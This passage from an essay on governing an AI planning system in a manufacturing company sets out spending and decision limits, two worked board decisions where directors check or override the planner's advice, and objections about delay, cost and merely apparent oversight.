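| Equipment and buildings | None | Up to £500,000 per project and £2 million a year | Anything above either limit |
| Job cuts and closures | None | Up to 10 jobs a year | More than 10 jobs, and which site closes |
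| Buying or selling a business | None | None | Every case |
| The planner's goals and limits | None | May tighten limits | May change goals or raise limits |

Contracts with the same supplier within a year count as one, so neither the planner nor a manager can split a large order. Any shift manager can halt the planner.

In the ordinary decision, the planner recommends a £1.8 million coating line because it forecasts growing demand. The directors get the papers two weeks before the meeting and write their notes before opening the planner's recommendation. Four are in favour. An outside engineer, paid £15,000, checks the forecast against the original orders and finds that many came from a hotel chain whose refurbishment has ended.

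The planner had estimated that the line would earn £350,000 a year for ten years, which is worth £2.15 million today at a 10 percent discount rate. Without the hotel chain it would earn £220,000 a year, worth £1.35 million, and so lose £450,000. Cancelling now would cost only £60,000, and the directors refuse. The engineer's check would be worth its fee if more than one check in 30 prevented a loss of that size.

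The urgent decision comes on a Friday evening, when a fire closes the factory that makes the company's control boards. The company has enough boards for nine days, after which each day without production would cost £90,000. The planner finds a distributor selling six months' supply for £1.4 million, in an offer that expires at noon on Sunday.

This is above the managers' limit, but the board has authorised any three directors, including two non-executives, to act as a committee on urgent purchases up to £2 million. They meet online on Saturday morning. There is no time for an outside report, but they still note their own views first, and the operations manager calls the usual supplier on a number from the company's files. The supplier expects to resume deliveries from another site in seven weeks. The planner had no access to this information.

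The committee refuses the order. Managers instead buy eight weeks' supply for £500,000, within their own spending limit. Each board costs 16 percent more, but the company spends £900,000 less and has 16 days to spare if the supplier is late. The committee reports to the full board of directors, and the log records why the committee did not follow the planner's advice.

### Delay, cost and false reassurance

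Managers may object that these proposals slow the company down. In the Board Intelligence survey, 86 percent of directors said that board processes had contributed to a delayed, rushed or poor decision in the previous six months. Because the question combines delay with haste, the result doesn't show that boards are too slow. The oven company lost nothing by waiting until Saturday morning because the offer was still open, but the same wait would lose it a good offer that lasted only an hour. A board that expects such offers should raise the managers' limit for them beforehand rather than pretend to review them.

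Cost is a stronger objection for smaller companies. Suppose the oven company makes six large decisions a year and spends £90,000 on outside checks, £27,000 on the directors' extra time, and £60,000 on the exercises and halts. The total of £177,000 is about 0.15 percent of sales, and preventing one £450,000 mistake every two and a half years would cover it. A company a tenth of the size might not recover the money. It could still adopt the limits and identity checks, which cost little, and pay for a second source only when a decision could threaten its survival.

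The hardest objection to answer is that these measures could make a weak board look careful. Directors can copy one another's notes, hire a consultant who agrees with management and sign a log they haven't read. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight". More paperwork won't fix this, but planted errors can expose it if a poor result has consequences. A board that finds only one in five planted errors should stop relying on its own review until that review improves. Meanwhile, it could make fewer decisions, pay for more outside checks or, as Strine suggests, replace some of its members.

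Even a board that finds every planted error may override good advice. The test shows that directors can recognise a planted mistake, but the oven company will need many years of logged decisions to learn whether their judgment on questions such as a new coating line is better than the planner's.
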